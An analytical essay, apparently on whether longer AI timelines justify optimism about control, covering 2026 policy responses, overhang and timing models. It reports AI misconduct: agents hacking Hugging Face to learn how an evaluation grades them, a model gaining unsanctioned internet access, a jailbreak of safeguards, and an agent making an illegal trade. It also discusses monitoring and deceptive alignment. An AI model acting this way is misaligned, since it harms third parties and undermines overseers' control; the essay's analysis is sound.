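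Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later. They shared an underlying system, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted partners for cyber defense. On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

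The timing surprised even people who study AI policy. Just two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* had closed a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2030. (The order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.)

If dangerous AI appeared suddenly, this sort of speed could be very useful. It is less clear that the government had learned how to judge whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't give specific details of the security concern. The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According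 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

Anthropic wanted its product back, so its account isn't neutral, and the government hasn't made all of its reasoning public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports from anonymous sources that officials feared a China-linked group might use the bypass. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the order removed hardly any dangerous capability from the world. If the government had evidence it didn't share, other developers couldn't learn from it.

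An institution has learned from a failure if it would handle a different one better, rather than having only improvised a fix for the immediate problem with whatever powers it had. The June order was mostly improvisation, since the government used export controls to do something close to what it had just declined to authorize in an earlier order. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

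Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for the severity of such bypasses, which could help with later cases. It would rate a bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A regulator with this scale could have separated a minor bypass from a serious one before shutting down a model. But the scale is still a proposal, and Anthropic wants the government to write the rules into law.

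Without such rules, developers may not know what they have to do. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports the view of Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, that voluntary testing has in effect become an approval system with no clear standard. He wants government-certified independent auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework. Illinois will require audits that do at least part of this from 2028.

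### Two pauses at OpenAI

Companies can act even faster than governments, since they don't need anyone's permission to stop their own work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On August 7, it determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have cyber abilities at the "Critical" level in its safety rules. It then announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

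OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used to monitor only the kinds of work it considered riskiest, which left out some training runs in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing above a certain level of capability. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, or they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

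These changes address much more than the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI had learned something, but it took a real attack on another company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's safety rules dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI had three years to update them but began a full rewrite only after the incident.

In August, OpenAI tightened the controls separating risky work from the internet, but they weren't enough. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company paused training and testing of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

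OpenAI also now requires *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. This could be the most important change, because developers have to justify going ahead before they do it. Under the August rules, work continued until a monitor detected a problem. The new approach is closer to how Parson says people made nuclear power and aviation safe. But a safety case is unreliable if its evidence is weak, and Bowkis and colleagues warned that alignment researchers could easily become overconfident. OpenAI also judges its own safety cases for now.

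AI companies may not learn from each other's failures the way aircraft manufacturers do. When a flaw brings down an airliner, other manufacturers usually check for the same flaw. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. That may be true, but any company can say the same about a rival's failure, and a company that pauses alone risks losing ground. Axios also reports that all the leading companies now talk about "pacing" AI, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

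### What alarm can make up for

Alarm makes governments and companies act faster. In late May, industry objections were enough to delay even a voluntary review. About three weeks later, the same government effectively shut down two leading models. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules and warned of a "closing window". OpenAI also endorsed several California bills, including some it hadn't supported before, citing the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

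But alarm can fade. Some participants in Karger's studies lowered their risk estimates after governments responded to AI in 2023. Liu (2026) recounts that the next US administration rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight, then set up its own review framework in June 2026. This is a problem for Carla because if AI progresses slowly and nothing frightening happens for ten years, legislators will have more time to act but may see less reason to. They may then postpone rules, as the EU did, or repeal them.

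Alarm also speeds up some responses much more than others. A government can send a letter in a day, and a company can stop a training run within the hour. These responses worked in 2026 because developers cooperated and controlled the computers their models ran on. They would be much less useful against a model that thousands of people had copied, or one that had already escaped. Independent audits and technical standards might still work if a company wanted to hide a problem, but they take years to set up, and so far alarm hasn't shortened that time by much.

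Faster progress therefore probably hinders regulators more than alarm helps them. Someone who counts on regulation should become less confident if their timeline shortens, especially if they were counting on independent inspection. If Carla came to expect dangerous AI in January 2028, she could still count on published safety plans, incident reports and emergency orders. But Illinois's audit requirement would just be starting, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI in products would be seven months away.

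## Whether a later arrival could be more dangerous

Carla also assumes that nothing will get so much worse by 2070 that it cancels out what people have learned. She could be wrong because AI is harder to control in 2070 than if it had arrived sooner, or because some other disaster happens before then. Only the first would undermine her optimism about control. A nuclear war in 2050 would show that the wait was dangerous, but Carla could still have been right that people would have kept AI under control.

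### Computing power waiting for an idea

An *overhang* is a stock of unused computing power or know-how that lets AI capability jump once an obstacle is removed. Suppose human-level AI needs one more big idea, and nobody has it until 2070. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper, and companies fill data centers with them for other purposes. Whoever has the idea can immediately try it on a vast number of computers. In a few months, AI might get through stages that would have taken years with the chips of 2030.

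Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used overhang as an argument for starting early. His 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* divided possible futures into four, by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought "soon and slow" was the safest. If AGI comes soon, developers have less spare computing power, so they can't improve it as quickly, and people have more time to work out by experiment how to make it safe. Altman also thought short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate.

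The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rough idea of how much an overhang could matter. It assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, that four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research, and that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Suppose the company waits a year just before takeoff while its computing power quadruples, then devotes the usual share to making AI more capable. Takeoff would then last only about 11 months. People would gain twelve months before takeoff and lose seven during it, which is better for safety unless a month during takeoff is worth nearly twice as much for safety as a month before it. It might be, if safety research goes much better when researchers can study the real systems.

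The company could repeat the original 18-month takeoff with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. But a company in a close race would be tempted to use the extra computing power to go faster.

Lovely objects in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman later sought a big increase in the supply of AI chips, which would create the kind of abundance he had warned about. A commenter on a forum copy of the article adds that an earlier start guarantees a longer takeoff only if the end date is fixed. The end date isn't fixed, because whatever brings AGI forward may also bring forward everything that follows it.

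### Why progress was slow

Even if developers had spare computing power after a long delay, they might not catch up quickly. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for cases in which an outside event held up a technology, its main ingredient kept improving, and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend. He found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which the Second World War interrupted in 1939. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but nobody broke the record with a jet-powered car until 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend, and stalled again.

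A reader suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as another example. These restricted battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States later built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found the data too unreliable to use. He also thought that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation, and the United States did build those carriers during a world war.

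Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and suppliers invest less when a big customer stops buying. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* makes the last point about AI chips. One commenter disagreed, and estimated that a three-year pause would make the largest training run about 32,000 times bigger. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, assuming that all three would continue almost as if there were no pause. This assumption is most plausible if the pause covers only the largest training runs, since people would still buy chips to run existing models.

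All this concerns pauses imposed from outside. Carla expects slow progress because AI is technically difficult. Heninger treats that as a separate case, in which he did find something that looks like catching up. Optical cables improved along a steady trend until one generation depended on three separate changes working at the same time. That generation arrived late, and progress then jumped back to the trend. A delay caused by a hard technical problem might therefore end more abruptly than one caused by a government ban.

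Whether a later arrival would be more dangerous depends on what causes the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a slowdown needn't create an overhang if it results from more expensive computing or the slower spread of ideas. A developer who can't afford enough chips has no spare ones to use when the next idea arrives. Developers also learn from each training run how to carry out a larger one, so even with plenty of chips they probably wouldn't catch up completely after a slowdown.

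People with long timelines often say that today's methods won't be enough and that AI needs a new breakthrough. They should expect more overhang than people who think computing power will run short, and worry more that current safety research won't apply. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* thinks language models are unusually easy to instruct and monitor because their thinking is closely tied to the language they produce. The breakthrough might lead to systems that are harder to instruct and monitor, which could make decades of practice with language models much less useful than Carla expects.

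### More people who can build it

Cheaper computing also lets more people build dangerous AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives this as one reason hardware progress is probably bad. Small projects are more likely to succeed when computing is cheap, and Bostrom expects them to be less careful. Developers can also rely more on brute force, so they may succeed without understanding what they have built.

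Carla's 1% might be right for the most careful developer in 2070 but much too low for the world. If twenty developers can build dangerous AI, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. To bring the total down to 1%, each developer would have to reduce its risk to about 0.05%. This calculation is pessimistic, since developers could share their safety methods and the first well-controlled systems might help stop reckless latecomers. But there could also be far more than twenty developers. Bostrom mentions the extreme possibility that a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern it.

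A delay can also use up the leading country's advantage over its rivals. The AI Futures Project puts this lead at four to eight months, and estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, development can therefore last at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus a year's delay). Keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe close to 1% takes at least 17 months of safety research, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. If the research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it takes 34 months, which exceeds the limit, and the leader has to choose between safety and staying ahead.

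Slow progress for technical reasons is better in this respect, because the rival faces the same difficulties. Still, it is hard to keep a lead for forty years. By 2070 several countries might be equally advanced, and none could take even a few extra months for caution without risking falling behind.

Faster progress doesn't always make the race more dangerous, though. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected date of AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market. Carla therefore can't assume that whatever slows AI down also makes the competition safer.

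Quiet years could also bring complacency. Bostrom worries that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and nothing terrible happens, later warnings will be easier to dismiss. He thinks a pause that comes too early could have the same effect. Complacency would mostly slow preparation. Suppose Carla's conditional risk is 28% for arrival in 2028, as before, and preparation reduces that risk by 6% of its value each year. The risk would be 2.1% for arrival in 2070. If complacency halved the rate of reduction to 3%, the risk would be 7.8%, nearly four times as high but still much lower than in 2028. Complacency would make later arrival more dangerous than earlier arrival only if people let safeguards decay, or if AI became harder to control faster than they prepared.

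### Risks that build up and risks that people face once

The other danger of waiting is that some risks grow with time, whether or not AI gets harder to control. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk* comes from being in a particular situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new situation, such as a world with superintelligence. People face it once, at the transition, and delaying the transition doesn't in itself increase it.

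If superintelligence is a step risk, waiting helps as long as people use the time to make the step safer. But in the meantime they remain exposed to every state risk, including some that a safe superintelligence might remove. A pause in developing stronger models prevents new steps, but people still face the state risks of the models already in use.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the two kinds of risk using rough numbers. He guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if someone had built it that year, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters pose much less existential risk, about 1 in 10,000 per century in total. New technologies such as synthetic biology are more dangerous, but to offset that yearly reduction they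 would have to carry about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe every year, or 63% over a century. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but other hazards would make waiting a mistake only if those estimates were badly wrong.

The balance changes once AI is fairly safe, because there is less risk left for research to remove. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) turns this into a rule. Humanity's chance of success is the chance of surviving everything else until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. People should therefore wait as long as the second chance rises proportionally faster than the first one falls. If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate *s* and other hazards have a constant rate *h*, the time to launch is when the risk from AI reaches

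> h ÷ (h + s)

With Binder's example rates of 0.1% a year for *h* and 10% a year for *s*, this threshold is about 1%. With Carla's slower rate of 6% for *s*, it is about 1.6%, and her estimate falls from 28% to that level in about 2074. If she is right about how fast preparation reduces the risk, and other hazards are only about 0.1% a year, 2070 is close to the ideal date.

A government that fears a nuclear attack by a rival will put its own chance of destruction higher than humanity's, so under the rule it should launch AI sooner. If it puts its own chance at 1% a year, it should accept a 9% risk from AI, even with Binder's faster safety progress. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger to humanity, by lowering the risk just enough to persuade such a government to go ahead.

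Some economists doubt that slower technological progress is safer in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if any risky technology already exists, stopping all progress isn't safe. Faster growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. But their argument is about technology as a whole, and a country could slow down AI while speeding up other technologies, such as vaccines.

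### Bostrom's risky surgery

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die first.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, since they have about 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone will die at launch. People would then live longer on average if superintelligence were launched now than if it were never launched, unless the risk of everyone dying was above 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

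They can also wait, and in the basic model the risk from AI then falls by a fixed fraction each year. The best delay is longer when that fraction is moderate than when it is very small or very large. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% of its value each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and if it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is less than two years. Across most of the starting risks and rates of progress that Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years.

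These results depend heavily on whose interests the model includes. After the nine-year delay, the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%. Under Binder's rule, with nearly the same rate of safety progress, the wait continues until that risk is about 1%. Most of the difference comes from the assumed risk of waiting, since Binder uses a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity goes extinct and Bostrom uses a 2.5% yearly chance that each living person dies. Concern for future generations as well would justify waiting much longer than Bostrom's model does. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk but left it for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

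The basic model, however, assumes that AI gets safer every year, and the only reason to hurry is that people keep dying of other causes. Carla could accept all of it and still expect people to control AI in 2070, though she would have to regret the delay.

The more detailed versions weaken her case. When Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI is built, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He also adds safety tests, so that people launch sooner if the AI passes and wait longer if it fails. This makes a deliberate delay more attractive, because people can extend it while safety research is going well and end it when the research stalls.

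In practice, those who start a pause might not end it. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, and Heninger thinks most temporary bans get extensions. AI Impacts suggests avoiding a fixed expiry date, for example by gradually raising a limit on computing power, which would also release any overhang slowly. But if progress is slow during Carla's forty years because nobody knows how to build dangerous AI, nobody can end the wait when safety research stalls in 2045 or make the breakthrough arrive gradually.

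### Two curves

The table shows two ways Carla's conditional risk might change with the date of arrival. The first column of percentages continues the example above, with preparation alone reducing the risk by 6% a year. The second includes the same preparation, but each year of waiting also adds 0.2 percentage points, because more people can build dangerous AI and the overhang grows.

| Dangerous AI arrives | Preparation only | Preparation and growing dangers |
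|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 28% | 28% |
| 2038 | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| 2048 | 8.1% | 12.1% |
| 2063 | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| 2080 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| 2100 | 0.3% | 14.7% |

On the first curve, a longer timeline always supports more optimism. The second curve falls until about 2063 and then rises, because by then preparation removes less than 0.2 points a year. Someone who accepts the second curve and expects dangerous AI in 2100 should therefore become more optimistic on learning that it will arrive in 2063, but much less optimistic on learning that it will arrive in 2028.

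Later arrival would be worse from the beginning only if the new dangers grew faster than preparation reduced the old ones. In the first year, preparation removes about 1.7 points, more than eight times what the growing dangers add in the table. A long wait for a single breakthrough could come closer to meeting this condition, particularly if little of the preparation applied to the new kind of AI.

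If the second curve is right, Carla's estimate for 2070 should be about 10.5% instead of 2.1%. She would still have reason to prefer 2070 to 2028, but she could no longer call the risk low just because dangerous AI was a long way off.

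## Optimism about control that does not rely on long timelines

Carla becomes less confident about controlling AI when she can no longer count on having forty years. But if Boris's reasons for thinking AI is easy to control don't depend on when it arrives, he could learn that dangerous AI was coming in 2028 and stay almost as calm. Some researchers hold views like this, so not all optimism about control comes from skepticism about short timelines.

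### Four combinations of views

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed, thought in 2019 that AI was at least a century away. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within a few years if the current race continues, and thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control. The skeptics in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues expected humans to stay in charge for centuries, but gave AI a 30% chance of eventually going very badly.

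People who expect both short timelines and easy control are harder to find. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, is a surprising example. In a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive in five to ten years and expected future systems to be safe by construction.

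| | Control probably easy | Control probably hard |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives within about ten years | Yann LeCun (human-level AI) | Daniel Kokotajlo (superintelligence) |
| AI arrives much later | Robin Hanson in 2019 (human-level AI) | The median skeptic (AI displaces humans) |

LeCun is much more doubtful about superintelligence, and he would join Hanson in the bottom row if the table used that milestone. The columns also simplify people's views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2026 "Nobel-level" AI research in several fields within two years (Fortune, 2026). He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. That is alarming, but it still means he thinks things probably won't go that badly.

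A date alone doesn't show whether someone's optimism depends on time. The estimate of David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is better evidence. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment makes no further progress. Carla couldn't keep her 1% under that assumption. Dalrymple's figure is still high for an optimist, but it doesn't rely on decades of future research.

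### Direct access to the system

Pope and Belrose's 2023 essay, the source of the 1% estimate mentioned at the beginning, argues that developers have much more control over AI systems than parents and teachers have over children. Parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside, with rewards, punishments and good examples, yet most children turn out reasonably well. AI developers can read and change every one of the billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that make up a neural network. They train the network by *gradient descent*, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's score and then adjusts all the weights to improve it. Developers can also control the system's inputs, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

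Pope and Belrose give two reasons for optimism about controlling AI that don't depend on when dangerous AI arrives. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes their argument that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill its developers, because the circuitry behind the plan could be doing something useful instead. They also argue that models learn human values early in training. If so, a model might have decent goals before it was clever enough to hide bad ones.

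Steven Byrnes, who wrote that reply, accepts that developers can see and change all the weights but doubts that they understand them. An airplane's designers can probably explain fairly quickly why it pitches left in unusually thin air, but it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that people can probably work out what is going on inside AI systems eventually, but that this research is slow and it matters whether they succeed before dangerous AI arrives. Developers may therefore need years to make full use of their access to the weights.

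The argument that training would remove secret plots also has a gap. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change affects the score, and a deceptively aligned system may score just as well as an honest one. Pope and Belrose can reply that the plot still wastes circuitry, but nobody knows whether it would waste enough for training to remove it. Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it.

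Some recent evidence supports Pope and Belrose. In a 2025 experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a simple detector for signs of lying inside a model, then trained the model to avoid setting it off. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, although it could have learned to fool the detector instead. Access to the weights makes this kind of training possible, and nobody can do the same with a human liar. But this is only one experiment, on a type of lie that the researchers already knew how to recognize.

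OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which is evidence against this optimism. Gradient descent gives developers a lot of control over which behavior scores well, but that behavior isn't always what they want. A system can learn to pursue the score itself, even though its developers can read every weight.

Byrnes also objects that people may not bother to use a solution to the control problem, even an easy one. OpenAI's failure to take known precautions before the Hugging Face attack is a good example.

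Byrnes also argues that the essay applies only if future AI resembles today's language models. A system that keeps changing its weights as it works, as a brain does, might no longer be the system that developers tested. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models. She thinks it works for almost any system trained by adjusting its weights directly, and that developers can include continued learning in their tests.

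If Byrnes is right about this, short timelines should make Pope and Belrose more optimistic. Suppose the risk is 1% if dangerous AI resembles today's language models and 10% if it doesn't, and that the chance of a close resemblance is 90% for AI that arrives in 2028 but only 30% for AI that arrives in 2070. The risk is then 1.9% if dangerous AI arrives in 2028 and 7.3% if it arrives in 2070. Carla's risk estimates instead fall the later AI arrives.

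### Alignment by default

Optimists who believe in *alignment by default* think ordinary training will give AI systems good enough goals without any special breakthrough. *Alignment By Default*, an early statement of the idea, gave it only about a 10% chance. The idea became more popular after developers changed how they train AI. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Many impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value.

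Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says he is fairly but not fully convinced that current methods will be enough. He gives the example of an AI trading agent that Apollo Research, a safety lab, put under pressure. After its managers told it about a secret merger and hinted that they were counting on the agent, it made an illegal trade. The agent almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such behavior, and almost always did when they encouraged it.

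Garriga-Alonso thinks this looks like an employee trying to please the boss, which is much less worrying than a system with goals of its own. He is probably right about that experiment. But a system that breaks the law when its boss hints that it should isn't very safe either, because some bosses will hint at harmful things.

An AI could also understand values without sharing them, as a con artist may understand kindness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the fear that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that these drives will lead to disaster when AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. A model could talk sensibly about ethics and still have such drives.

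Garriga-Alonso's best answer is that current models would reveal a plot in the reasoning they often write out before they act, because they aren't clever enough to hide it there unless developers train them to. He had never seen a model scheme to take over the world. This is good evidence about the models he was discussing, but it will be weaker for later models if they learn to reason covertly.

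The larger uncertainty is about systems smarter than the people overseeing them. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says methods for overseeing stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to break down once models far exceed human ability.

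Greenblatt has written that people could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7% if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. He thinks the risk depends a lot on how hard people try, so his view differs from both alignment by default and timeline skepticism. If dangerous AI came in 2028, Greenblatt would judge the risk by how much effort people were making, whereas Garriga-Alonso thinks "the tools we have now will probably suffice." That may be why Garriga-Alonso doesn't give a date for AGI, since the date hardly matters if he is right.

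### Tools without goals

Some people expect even very advanced AI to answer questions and carry out instructions without wanting anything for itself. Such an AI would not resist being switched off, just as a calculator doesn't. If they are right, people don't need forty years to work out how to give AI good goals.

Some AI systems could stay like this, but that wouldn't stop people from building other kinds. Byrnes lists several reasons someone might deliberately build an AI that badly wants to achieve something. Its owner might want to win a war, make a lot of money or invent a better solar cell. Other people might think it wrong to make only obedient machines, or just want to see what happens. Companies already sell agents that pursue goals for their users, so it would be optimistic to expect everyone to stop at question-answering.

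An AI system may be able to cause trouble without having goals of its own. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents in the 2026 incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed OpenAI's badly designed *sandboxes*, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. If he is right, the agents attacked another company only because they were trying to do well on their assigned task. That would ease worries about rebellion, but obedient systems could still cause trouble if nobody contains them properly.

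The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun but is far more worried about AI, hopes to make safe tools deliberately. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes LawZero, which he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Its researchers are trying to build an honest AI that can act as a guardrail on other systems. Pessimists can support this work too, but the research needs time, which someone convinced that AI tools are harmless would say is unnecessary.

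### What AI experts believe about tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether future AI would be a tool. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, engineering and mathematics.

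Field found that answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems wouldn't have their own goals, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The table shows the percentage of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, and each group's average rating.

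| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
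| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The beliefs within each of the two "perspectives" can be only weakly related. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers' averages come from at most about ten people, many of them from a single fellowship. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

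Field's survey asked when people should build AGI, not when respondents expected it to be built, so it is weaker evidence about timelines than it first appears. Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner. This fits optimism that doesn't depend on long timelines, because someone who thought safety required forty more years of work would be unlikely to want developers to hurry. But respondents who wanted AGI soon may still have expected it to take a long time.

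Only the last statement in the table is about how far away AGI is, and it combines a forecast with a judgment about whether to worry. Field reports that agreement with it correlated strongly with other beliefs, so timeline skepticism and the tool view may well overlap, but they aren't the same. Since 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, at least 19% must have agreed with both, if the same people answered both questions.

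Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with research on overseeing advanced AI thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the research well. Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the skepticism. Skepticism could also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried about a danger have little reason to read about it.

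### AI systems that check one another

Another hope is that dangerous systems will have to contend with many other AI systems, some of which will side with people. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander imagines a cake-making robot that secretly wants to fill the world with sugar crystals. It might conspire with a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals, but it might do better to report that robot to humans in exchange for some sugar. The robots have no more reason to trust each other than to trust humans, and they would have to plan a revolt in secret.

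If a system needs twenty others to join its plot and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only about 12%. But if all twenty are copies of the same model and would make the same choice, that chance rises to 90%. Alexander worries about this too, because a company that can afford to train a model can probably afford to run hundreds of millions of copies. AI systems are therefore much better checks on one another if they come from different developers or have different training.

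The checkers also have to be nearly as capable as the systems they check. Alexander gives the example of an AI that discovers how to turn a virus into a terrible weapon. If slightly weaker systems have already spotted the danger, people can have a vaccine ready. This works whether the dangerous system arrives in 2030 or 2070, but it fails if that system is so far ahead that the others could not have spotted the danger.

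### Yann LeCun on time and on control

LeCun often makes claims about timelines and control in the same interview. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers an October 2026 event in Seoul where he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that because AI advances gradually in many fields, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and dominate people.

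The first of these claims will stop being true if AI keeps improving. LeCun told the same audience that current systems mostly reproduce existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions weaken the case for optimism, because an agent needs software skills to break out of a sandbox, and a company needs them to automate AI research.

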